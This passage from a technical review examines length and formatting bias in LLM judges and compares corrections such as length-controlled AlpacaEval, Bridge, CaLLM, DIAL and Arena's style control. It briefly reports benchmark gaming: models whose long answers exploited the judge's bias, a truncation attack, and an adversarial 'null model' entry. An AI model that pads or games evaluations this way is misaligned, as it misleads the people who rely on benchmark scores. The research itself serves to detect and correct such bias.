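| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

The correction made the scores much less sensitive to the prompt, but it worked better for some models than others. Mixtral's score now barely changes, but Claude 2.1 still gains five points when asked for detail, enough to match the June version of GPT-4 answering normally.

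On the leaderboard itself, that version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline. The biggest falls were among open models trained on preference data, such as a version of Mistral that averaged 2,616 characters and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues suggest that such models had exploited the judge's bias towards long answers. Their developers needn't have intended this, because the preferred answers in 14 commonly used preference datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones, as Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*.

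Dubois and colleagues emphasize that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Among the 38 models they compared, a typical model went from about four places away from its Arena rank to about two. The improvement is suggestive, but its bootstrap p-value of 0.07 misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, put it at 0.91 among 20 top models, the same as MT-Bench's and below the 0.94 of LMSYS's own competing benchmark. Strong models are closer together, so their order is harder to get right. LMSYS didn't list a figure for AlpacaEval without length control, so the comparison can't show whether the correction helped among top models.

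Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. One averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers. It raised the correlation only to 0.95, and the truncation attack added 40.8 points to a model's score. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It reached 0.96, and truncation added 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 under the regression, but it was more sensitive to prompts for short or detailed answers.

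Length control doesn't stop other kinds of gaming. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, notes that the leaderboard data has a "null model" at the top, an adversarial entry that gives the same reply to every instruction. The leaderboard has had no updates since December 2024, and some newer judges may need less correction for length. In *Reliability without Validity*, all 21 judges had length-bias scores below 0.011 on MT-Bench, although the study warns against extending this result to other prompts and tasks. However, three of Soumik's five judges still favoured longer answers.

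### Better rankings and single pairs

The correction changes a model's average score but leaves every recorded verdict as it was, so a ranking closer to Arena's doesn't show that the judge now agrees with people about more individual answers. Once the length term is removed, the regression's prediction for a pair depends only on the two models and the instruction, so it would be the same however good or bad the model's answer was. Someone who wanted corrected verdicts could subtract the length term from the judge's log-odds for each pair, but they would need to check the results against human labels for those pairs.

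AlpacaEval's comparison of judges shows that a judge can agree with people on more pairs of answers than another judge does, yet be worse at matching their ranking of models. Always picking the longer answer matches the human majority on 62.2% of pairs, compared with 57.3% for ChatGPT as a judge. But the length rule's ranking of models has a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, while ChatGPT's has 0.72. These correlations are rough because they cover only nine models, but the difference is large. The length rule ranks models badly because it inflates the score of any model that writes long answers.

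Another puzzle is why removing the length effect moved the ranking closer to Arena's, since Arena's voters may like long answers too. In AlpacaEval's crowd data, the judge's preference for longer answers was 0.75 in log-odds, and people's was 0.58. If these figures measured the effect of length alone, removing it should move the judge further from people, because reducing its preference to zero would widen the gap from 0.17 to 0.58.

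There are several possible explanations. The crowd data came from older models, before anyone had a leaderboard to game. The later benchmark also uses a different judge. Arena's visitors may care less about length than paid workers judging other people's prompts, and the improvement could be partly luck. The published results don't distinguish between them, and only the first would support the argument from gaming.

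### Length as information

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes we want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. Hu and colleagues object that longer answers tend to win because they contain more. They split the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, which doesn't depend on length and covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues estimate with a form of entropy.

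They tested this with GPT-4 Turbo as both writer and judge. The judge preferred the original answer to the same answer pasted three times, which was longer but added no information. It also preferred the original to answers full of broad, unrelated details. But it preferred detailed answers to normal ones, and normal ones to concise ones. Length alone therefore doesn't explain this judge's preferences. It is harder to say whether the judge was rewarding information, because in ordinary answers the entropy estimate rises steadily with the word count.

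If Hu and colleagues are right, the coefficient $\phi$ in the regression combines the effect of the judge's preference for length itself with the effect of the value of what the extra words contain. The regression estimates only the sum of these effects, so setting $\phi$ to zero removes both.

### Matching lengths before judging

Hu and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by having the judge compare each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of reference answers, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote to fit ranges from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words.

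They also recruited 25 people who work with language models to judge answers against both the usual baseline and the length-matched references. For GPT-4 Turbo's answers, the win rates were:

| Style of answer | People, usual baseline | Judge, usual baseline | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
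| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Length control moved the judge away from people in all three cases against the usual baseline, and the same happened with the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B. Over all nine cases, the judge's ordinary win rate differed from people's by an average of 3.9 points, and the length-controlled rate differed by 13.6. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) warns that this can happen when a correction removes something that both people and judges value, and some judges already value length less than people do.

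However, the length-controlled rate estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long, so it isn't supposed to match people's votes on answers of unequal length. Their votes at matched length are a fairer target. By that standard, the length-controlled rate was closer to people's votes than the ordinary rate in six of the nine cases, including all three in the table. But people preferred the detailed and logical answers to the merely detailed ones in both comparisons, and length control reversed that order for GPT-4 Turbo, which is an important error.

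The human votes also weaken the argument from gaming. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its win rate from 50% to 65.8% with the judge and to 61.6% with people. Since people favoured the more detailed answers almost as often as the judge did, the extra detail may simply be an improvement. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, people preferred the padded version only a third of the time. A correction for length alone treats extra detail and padding the same way.

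AdapAlpaca can help estimate how much of a model's improvement comes from length. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, a training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training made their answers about 40% longer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 points on AdapAlpaca. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose by 8.3 and 7.0 points. So most of the improvement remained when the opponent's answers were similar in length.

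At matched length, the judge's win rates differed from people's by about one percentage point on average, but this doesn't make AdapAlpaca a better leaderboard. It compares short answers with short references, which are easier to beat. GPT-4 Turbo's answers of under 200 words won only 20.7% of comparisons with its normal answers. Win rates therefore aren't directly comparable between models that write at different lengths.

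Another approach is to give every model the same word limit. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four models each had to summarize 200 news articles in a tenth of the article's length. Asking for a word count wasn't enough, because one model came within 10% of the target on only 7% of its first drafts. A program therefore counted the words and sent each draft back until it fitted. Before this, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Afterwards it won 57%, although the average difference in length between winner and loser was only about one word.

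That method suits summaries, where brevity is part of the task. For open questions, users may care how much a model chooses to write, and a fixed limit would remove that choice. The study also measured only the judges' consistency, so it doesn't show whether equal lengths brought their judgements closer to people's.

### Removing length inside the judge

Researchers with access to a judge's internal workings can try to remove the preference there. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did this with 41 open models. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict length from the activations, which gives a direction $u$ along which the activations vary with length. For a single direction of length 1, the removal works like this:

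$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The activations $h$ lose their component along $u$ and keep everything else. This changed the judges' average length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference in the other direction. Their agreement with human labels didn't change.

This is more direct evidence than a leaderboard correlation, because the intervention changes the judge's verdicts on individual pairs. It suggests that a judge can lose most of its length bias without getting better at predicting human preferences. Perhaps removing the bias corrected some verdicts and made about as many others wrong, as one would expect if extra length is sometimes padding and sometimes useful detail.

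Length also predicts human labels better in some datasets than in others. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained classifiers using only the lengths of the two answers, and these predicted the human label 59% of the time on Arena data and 62% on MT-Bench, but 49% on HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Removing a length preference could therefore reduce a judge's agreement with human labels on the first two datasets, but not on the third.

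Position bias has been traced partly to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching off the most important of these heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

The clearest evidence on how position affects human agreement comes from a simpler correction, which shows the judge the two answers in both orders and averages the results. Across 50 judges, this raised agreement with human labels on seven of eight benchmarks, and the overall average rose from 57.7% to 62.5%. On the eighth, the adversarial part of LLMBar, the worse answer is usually the longer one, and averaging lowered agreement from 48.3% to 45.6% because the judges' position bias had been hiding part of their length bias.

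## Correcting a judge relative to human preferences

Removal methods such as length control use human labels only to check the result. A developer who has some labels can instead estimate the difference between a feature's effect on the judge and its effect on people, and correct only that difference. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, by Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, argues that if the goal is agreement with people, corrections should be relative to people's preferences, because removing something that both people and judges value can push the two further apart. As shown earlier, this happens whenever the judge's liking for a feature is between zero and twice people's. Their method, Bridge, estimates the difference and tests whether it could be due to chance.

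### How Bridge works

Bridge gives each pair of answers a human score $Z^h$, which nobody observes directly. A high score means that people tend to prefer answer B, and a low one that they tend to prefer A. Two cut-offs, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, turn the score into probabilities:

$$P(A)=\sigma(\alpha_1-Z^h),\qquad P(B)=1-\sigma(\alpha_2-Z^h)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and a tie gets the remaining probability. With cut-offs of −0.5 and 0.5 and a score of 1, people choose A 18% of the time, call a tie 20% and choose B 62%. For single answers rated from 1 to 5, the model works the same way with four cut-offs.

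The judge has its own cut-offs and its own score, which is a scaled copy of the human score plus a term for each feature:

$$Z^l=\beta Z^h+\gamma_1X_1+\gamma_2X_2+\dots$$

Each $X$ measures how the two answers differ in one feature, such as how much longer B is. The human score already includes people's liking for that feature. If people give it a weight of $h$, the judge gives it $l$, and $\beta$ is 1, then $\gamma=l-h$. So $\gamma$ is zero when the feature influences the judge as much as it influences people, even if that influence is large. A judge that ignored length would have a $\gamma$ of $-h$ for it.

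Since the human scores are unknown, Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the coefficients with what they call the logit trick:

1. Get the judge's probability for each possible verdict. Some models report these probabilities, and for others a program can run the judge many times and count.
2. Find the score and cut-offs that best reproduce those probabilities. With only two possible verdicts, the score is just the log-odds, so a probability of 80% becomes 1.39.
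3. Fit a regression that predicts the human labels from the judge's scores and the features, and work out $\beta$ and the $\gamma$s from its coefficients.

The corrected score is $(Z^l-\gamma X)/\beta$. Suppose the judge gives B an 80% chance, B is one standard deviation longer than A, $\beta$ is 1 and the length coefficient is −0.5. The corrected score is 1.39 + 0.5 = 1.89, or an 87% chance for B. Here the correction strengthens the judge's preference for the longer answer, whereas length control would weaken a preference that came from length.

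To test a coefficient, Bridge divides it by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. An estimate of −0.5 with a standard error of 0.2 has a p-value of about 0.01. Testing 37 features at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average even if no difference existed, so Maia Polo and colleagues also adjust the p-values to limit the share of false positives among the significant results.

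A test of Bridge used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the human raters, then prompted the same model, as the judge, to penalize one kind of formatting. Bridge detected the penalty but did not always attribute it to the right kind of formatting. When the prompt told the judge to penalize headers, Bridge estimated a coefficient of −1.0 for headers and −3.1 for lists. This error could come from the judge as much as from Bridge, since a model told to penalize headers may also penalize lists.

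### Where judges and people differed

Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to human ratings of 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, which people had scored against detailed rubrics, and to human votes on 5,000 single-question conversations from Chatbot Arena. The judges were three GPT models and three open models, including two built specifically for judging.

Three features showed significant differences for all six judges on Arena:

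| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
| Selene 1 Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus 2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |

By these estimates, the judges gave less credit than people did for length and creativity, and more for bold text. Each coefficient is on its judge's own scale, so GPT-4.1 nano isn't necessarily four times as far from people as GPT-4.1 is.

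On BigGen Bench, all six judges again undervalued length, with coefficients from −0.39 to −0.83, but showed no significant difference for creativity or bold text. The creativity result may therefore be specific to Arena. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that Arena's visitors often come to play with the models, while nobody had told the judges to value creativity. However, the prompt for the three open judges did tell them to consider creativity "when needed". It also asked for concise answers, which may partly explain why those judges undervalued length. These instructions can't explain the GPT judges' results, because their prompt, adapted from AlpacaEval, mentioned neither creativity nor conciseness.

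On technical questions, none of the differences was significant. Maia Polo and colleagues inferred that judges and people differ mainly on subjective topics, but warned that splitting the data had left small samples. The estimates give little support to that inference. GPT-4.1's length coefficient was −0.60 on technical questions and −0.55 on the others, and most other judges' coefficients were also similar or larger on technical questions. These coefficients were significant before the adjustment for multiple tests. In a separate check, half of the Arena data revealed only 46% of the differences found in the full set, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that judges and people agree.

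Bridge also improved predictions of human verdicts, but most of the improvement came without any feature terms. Estimating only the scale $\beta$ and the cut-offs from 20 to 320 human labels adjusts how confident the judge is and how often it calls a tie. This beat the raw judge on accuracy, calibration and log loss (a penalty that grows when a predictor is confident and wrong). Adding features helped somewhat more, but clearly improved accuracy only on Arena. So a developer with a hundred labels should probably adjust the judge's confidence and tie frequency before correcting its preference for features such as bold text.

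### The conflict with length control

Dubois and colleagues designed length control on the assumption that the judge gives length too much credit, but Bridge's estimates suggest that judges give it too little. This disagreement isn't due to using different judges, because GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, had a length coefficient of −0.49 on BigGen Bench and −0.90 on Arena in Bridge's estimates. Maia Polo and colleagues think the results probably differ because their own study used single answers and pairs of answers, while Dubois and colleagues compared rankings of models.

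Averaging over answers doesn't by itself reverse a bias. If a judge gives every long answer too little credit, models that write long answers will rank too low, and removing the credit they do get will push them lower still. The explanation works only if differences in length between one model's answers have a different cause from differences in average length between models. Perhaps a model writes more when it has more to say, while the models that write most overall do so because of how their developers trained them. A judge could then underrate answers that are long for a good reason and still overrate models that always write long answers. Comparing a ranking of models based on Bridge's corrected verdicts with Arena's ranking would test this, but Maia Polo and colleagues report no such comparison.

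There is also a statistical explanation. Bridge's equation has no term for the judge's ordinary mistakes, and leaving them out can make a judge look biased when it isn't. Suppose the judge values length exactly as people do, but also makes an error $e$ on each pair that has nothing to do with length:

$$Z^h=q+hX,\qquad Z^l=q+hX+e$$

If the errors vary as much as quality $q$ does, the best guess of $q$ is half of what remains of the judge's score after subtracting $hX$. The best guess of the human score is then

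$$\tfrac12(Z^l-hX)+hX=\tfrac12Z^l+\tfrac12hX$$

In Bridge's model, this corresponds to $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=-h$. With $h=0.5$, Bridge would report a length coefficient of −0.5 for a judge whose preference for length matches people's exactly. A longer answer is more likely to win the human vote than the judge's score suggests, because the score is unreliable and length adds some information. Adding credit for length would therefore improve the prediction, but that improvement wouldn't show that the judge favours brevity.

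Simple counts fit this explanation better than they fit a strong preference for brevity. In AlpacaEval's crowd data and in the spoken conversations that Du and colleagues studied, every judge's rate of choosing the longer answer was within five points of people's. In the table above, every judge's creativity coefficient is between 59% and 68% of its length coefficient, although the length coefficients vary almost fourfold. Maia Polo and colleagues see such similarities as a sign that judges share biases because of similar training. But the same pattern would appear if the information that length and creativity add to a judge's score were about the same for every judge, and the judges differed mainly in how reliable their scores were.

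Random errors by the judges don't explain the finding about bold text as easily. If people like bold text, such errors would make the coefficient for bold text negative, but all six coefficients are positive. So the evidence that these judges overvalue bold text is stronger than the evidence that they undervalue length.

Neither conclusion is causal. As Maia Polo and colleagues point out, they studied existing answers without altering them, so a feature's coefficient could be due to something else that tends to accompany the feature. The result for creativity is especially uncertain because GPT-4o-mini rated each answer's creativity without seeing the question.

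### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing one feature and asking both people and judges about the result. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with the pairs described earlier, in which GPT-4o wrote both versions of each answer. They also looked at how often people had chosen answers with each feature in the data used to train the reward models, where nobody had controlled what else differed. The two methods give very different pictures of what people like:

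| Feature | Chosen by people in the training data | Chosen by people in the controlled pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists and other structure | 65.5% | about 90% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% |

In the training data, people seem to like jargon slightly, perhaps because knowledgeable answers often contain it, but in the controlled pairs they clearly dislike it. Some of the difference may come from the rewriting, which produced heavier jargon than most answers contain, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" for "healthy blood pressure". Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that features stand out more when nothing else varies. Still, a correction based only on ordinary votes could use the wrong target for either feature.

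The experiment also covered three commercial LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They preferred the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They differed from people most on length and vagueness, and overvalued both. This is consistent with Bridge's result for length, because the longer versions in these pairs were meant to add words but no substance, while long answers on Arena often contain more substance.

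Bharadwaj and colleagues measured bias by comparing reward models with people, but their correction didn't aim to match people's preferences. To make training pairs, they took an answer that people had rejected and had GPT-4o add the feature to it. The version with the feature therefore always lost, even for structure, which people liked. Averaged over the five features, the gap between how often the reward models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the small, uncertain rises in disagreement for structure and flattery, mentioned earlier, to overcorrection, which Maia Polo and colleagues warned about. The right target would have been a training set in which the version with the feature won as often as people chose it.

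### When a bias can't be measured

Many developers have thousands of a judge's verdicts but no human labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that, if every answer has its own unknown quality, developers can't correct for length by adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it to the judge's verdicts, and subtracting the estimated effect.

In their model, the judge's preference for answer $a$ over answer $b$, in log-odds, is

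$$\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is its length, $c$ is the judge's preference for length, and $\kappa$ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Now add $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. The extra $\delta(x_a-x_b)$ from the quality terms cancels the loss from the length term, so every predicted verdict stays the same. Suppose a long answer ($x=1$) beats a short one ($x=0$) by 0.5 in log-odds. All of these explanations fit equally well:

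| Quality of long answer | Quality of short answer | Judge's preference for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Software will still return a single estimate, because statisticians usually add prior assumptions that favour small values, and the estimate then comes from those assumptions. In effect, the program treats quality as unrelated to length and counts any part of the judge's preferences that correlates with length as bias. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of answers. Increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold gave no information about $c$.

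The preference for the first position doesn't have this problem, because a program can show the same two answers in both orders. The equivalent for length is to write the same content in a short and a long version. Both versions then have the same quality score, which cancels when the judge compares them and leaves the length effect. With 40 such pairs, the data determined $c$ well. Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs that work on the same principle.

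Human labels also help, but they let us estimate how the judge's taste for a feature differs from people's, rather than the judge's taste itself. For an answer with the feature, the judge's verdicts give $q+l$ and people's verdicts give $q+h$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $l-h$, the difference that Bridge estimates, without having to separate quality from taste. So matching a judge to people takes less information than removing a feature's influence entirely. But the subtraction works only if people and the judge agree on $q$, the assumption that caused trouble for Bridge's length estimates.

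The proof does not apply to length-controlled AlpacaEval because that method assigns a quality score to each model rather than to each answer. A model's answers vary in length while its score stays the same, so the regression can estimate the effect of length. The method has to assume that, after accounting for differences between instructions, a model's longer answers don't tend to be better than its shorter ones.

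Since the usual correction assumes that length and quality are unrelated, it should help when that is true and do harm when it isn't. Xu and colleagues found both:

| Test | What length meant | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Elaboration without content | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Built answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Elaboration without content | 0.93 | 0.87 |
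| SummEval summaries | Better summaries tended to be longer | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar answers | Better answers tended to be longer | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The figures are the share of the truly best answers that the judge's ranking put at the top. The researchers made the built answers by combining true and false statements, so they knew which were best, and added empty elaboration to some of them at random. The correction raised this share by 0.20 to 0.32 for five of the cheaper judges. It made no difference for seven stronger judges, which already ranked the answers perfectly, and slightly lowered the share for Claude Haiku 4.5, which preferred short answers. Nectar's "truth" is a ranking by GPT-4, so the drop there only means less agreement with another LLM judge. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the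 set-up.

These tests also help explain why studies of length disagree. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version in every pair with equal content, but it marked down answers that contained obvious filler. It rewarded the appearance of substance, which word count measures poorly.

For developers who can't produce paired versions, Xu and colleagues propose applying the correction only if the corrected judge agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the original does. With ten or more comparisons, this check never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but those trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. Even with 40 comparisons, the check applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time. This raised the average share of top answers found from 0.61 to 0.76, while always applying the correction would have raised it to 0.85.

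The check does not determine whose labels to trust. On the part of LLMBar where superficial appeal most easily misled the judge, a length and formatting correction fitted to the benchmark's labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement from 58% to 86%. With labels from casual voters who like long answers, the check might well result in leaving the same correction off.

### Finding biases without a list

Bridge and the correction that Xu and colleagues studied need someone to name the features first. HUB-J, a method from *Auditing the Judge* (ICML 2026), instead searches cases where the judge and people disagree for features that could explain why. In cases where they agree, it then changes one of those features in the answers and measures how far the judge's decision moves. A regression removes the estimated effect from the judge's verdicts, with no retraining. The method found both known and new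 biases and reduced the number of verdicts that changed because of them.

HUB-J uses human preferences to find a bias, but it measures the bias's strength by the judge's reaction alone. If people would also have changed their minds about the altered answers, removing the judge's whole reaction overcorrects. In the earlier notation, HUB-J measures $l$, while a correction that matches people needs $l-h$. Fewer changed verdicts count as success under the zero-effect standard, but they can't show whether the corrected judge is closer to human judgement.

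CaLLM, from *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), compares the judge's probabilities with human choices throughout. It builds on multicalibration, which requires a judge's probabilities to be right within many groups of pairs at once, as well as overall. The difference matters because errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 70% chance in 100 pairs:

| Pairs | Judge's probability for A | People who chose A |
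| --- | --- | --- |
| A is longer (50 pairs) | 70% | 80% |
| A is shorter (50 pairs) | 70% | 60% |
| All 100 pairs | 70% | 70% |

The judge is perfectly calibrated overall, but it undervalues length by ten points in one direction and ten in the other. CaLLM's definition of bias for a group $g$ is the largest such gap at any level of confidence:

$$\text{bias}_g=\max_I\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y-f(X)\mid X\in g,\ f(X)\in I\big]\Big|$$

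Here $Y$ is 1 if people chose A and 0 if they chose B, $f(X)$ is the judge's probability for A, and $I$ is a range of probabilities, such as 60% to 80%. Length can heavily influence a judge without making it biased under this definition, as long as length influences people's choices in the same way.

To find groups that nobody has named, CaLLM turns both answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. An algorithm then uses the difference between the two embeddings to find kinds of pairs on which the judge's probabilities are off, and adjusts those probabilities. This works only if the embeddings contain enough information to predict the errors. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proves that a judge can be calibrated on everything in the algorithm's input and still be biased within a hidden group. The developer can fix this by adding group membership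 to that input.

A correction of this kind could in principle make probabilities more accurate but verdicts worse. The paper therefore derives a condition under which accuracy must rise:

$$\text{gain in accuracy}\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,|2f^*(X)-1|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{verdict changed}\}\,\big]-2\alpha(\tau^\uparrow+\tau^\downarrow)$$

Here $f^*$ is the corrected probability. Only changed verdicts can affect accuracy. Suppose ten verdicts in 100 change, and the corrected judge gives each new verdict a 60% chance of being right. If those probabilities are accurate, six of the new verdicts are right, compared with four of the old ones, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. The last term subtracts an allowance for imperfect calibration. In it, $\alpha$ is the size of the error allowed, and the $\tau$s scale that error for the two directions in which a verdict can change. The result also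 requires the algorithm to calibrate the pairs on which the original judge chose A separately from those on which it chose B. With perfect calibration, every set of changes made with some confidence improves accuracy on average. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the human labels, including any poor ones.

The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. CaLLM reduced the typical calibration error linked to position by 64%, to length by 60%, and to answers from the judge's own model family by 46%. No competing method reduced these errors by more than 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, and from about 63% to 68% on Arena votes. Naming the groups reduced the remaining length error by about a third.

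CaLLM was also compared with length control, which was applied here to individual human choices rather than to a leaderboard. Length control therefore reduced the typical length error by no more than 22%, and CaLLM matched or beat its accuracy on every dataset. This supports the claim by Maia Polo and colleagues that removing the length effect is a poor way to match people's choices on single pairs. But the comparison favored CaLLM, because it learned from human labels and length control didn't. In all 14 comparisons with simpler calibration methods that also used labels, CaLLM still had the lower error.

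CaLLM needs far more labels than Bridge does. On Arena data, it learned from about 43,000 votes at a time. The gains were largest on the biggest datasets, and the guarantees get weaker for rare groups. CaLLM also counts an unreliable judge as biased, for the same reason that Bridge can. When the judge's probability carries little information, length helps predict the vote even if the judge favors length exactly as much as people do. The distinction between unreliability and bias matters for measuring the judge's preferences, but not for predicting votes accurately.

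### Ranking models with few human votes

Leaderboard builders care about the order of models more than about single verdicts, and may have only a few hundred human votes. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, combine those votes with a much larger number of verdicts from several LLM judges:

1. For each judge, fit a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for position, so that a judge's habit of choosing the first answer doesn't affect the models' scores.
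2. Find the pattern that the judges' scores have in common, which serves as a consensus.
3. Use the human votes to adapt this consensus to people's preferences.

The last step has two versions. The anchored version keeps the consensus fixed and uses the human votes to estimate a single number, which stretches or shrinks the gaps between models. This requires much less data. With 20 models, estimating every score from human votes alone means estimating 19 numbers, and the expected error from limited data is 19 times as large as with one number. But rescaling the gaps can't change the order of the models, unless the number is negative, which reverses it. If all the judges overrate models that write long answers, the anchored ranking will too, however many people vote.

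The adaptive version lets human votes change the consensus itself. It minimizes

$$\text{misfit to human votes}+\lambda\cdot\text{misfit to LLM verdicts}$$

and chooses $\lambda$ by estimating how well each setting would predict a human vote that it hadn't seen. If the consensus is good, a high $\lambda$ lets the judges' many verdicts fill in for missing votes. If it is poor, a low $\lambda$ keeps the result close to the votes. Cai and colleagues also work out when the fixed consensus beats human votes alone. For 20 models, the number of votes multiplied by the consensus's built-in error (its extra log loss on human votes, even with the best stretch) has to be below 9. At 800 votes, the consensus can be wrong by about 0.011 before it does more harm than good. At 8,000 votes the limit is a tenth of that.

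The researchers tested DIAL with more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, on 20 models from Chatbot Arena and smaller sets from MT-Bench and PandaLM. Both versions of DIAL ranked Arena's models well with few human votes. Fewer than 800 human votes alone sometimes gave no usable ranking, because a model that wins or loses all its comparisons gets an infinite score. With only 2,000 LLM verdicts, the adaptive version improved as human votes were added, but the anchored version hardly did.

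DIAL's advantage over simpler methods is small once there are enough votes. One competitor, which also calibrated an LLM consensus with human votes, beat human votes alone by 0.017 to 0.056 in Kendall's tau, or about two to five of the 190 pairs of models. It stayed within 0.013 of adaptive DIAL and was slightly ahead of it at 3,200 votes.

DIAL removes position effects completely, as the zero-effect standard requires, and relies on human votes to correct for all other differences. Because it has no term for length or formatting, it can move a ranking closer to people's without showing which of the judges' preferences caused the gap. Cai and colleagues also found that a single adjustment for everyone can fail for particular subgroups.

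## Correcting the human votes for style

Bridge, CaLLM and DIAL all take human votes as the target. But if length and formatting can sway a judge, they can sway voters too, and Arena adjusts its leaderboard for this. It leaves the votes unchanged but credits part of a win to the answer's style instead of the model. A judge that matches the votes can therefore still rank models differently from the adjusted leaderboard.

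### Arena's style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this adjustment, known as style control, in August of that year. It describes two imaginary models. One gives correct but terse answers, while the other is weaker on substance but writes long answers in attractive markdown. An ordinary Bradley-Terry score combines substance and style in one number. Style control separates them by adding style terms to the regression:

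$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\text{logistic}\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

The $\beta$s are the models' scores, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. The features are the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its counts of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. A program estimates the $\beta$s and $\gamma$s together from the votes, and the leaderboard shows only the $\beta$s.

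Each difference is relative to the two answers' total:

$$z=\text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\right)$$

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Length-controlled AlpacaEval would treat these two 20-token differences alike. Normalizing then puts all the features on a common scale, measured in standard deviations.

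LMSYS estimated these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters most. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer should win 56% of the time. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists more than triples, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

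Suppose the long-winded model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the terse model's, and it wins 53% of their battles, a lead of 0.12 in log-odds. Subtracting the length term of 0.25 leaves −0.13, so the long-winded model would win only 47% at equal length. Style control therefore ranks the terse model higher, although voters chose it less often.

On the real leaderboard, the ranks of some models changed considerably (several could share a rank):

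| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
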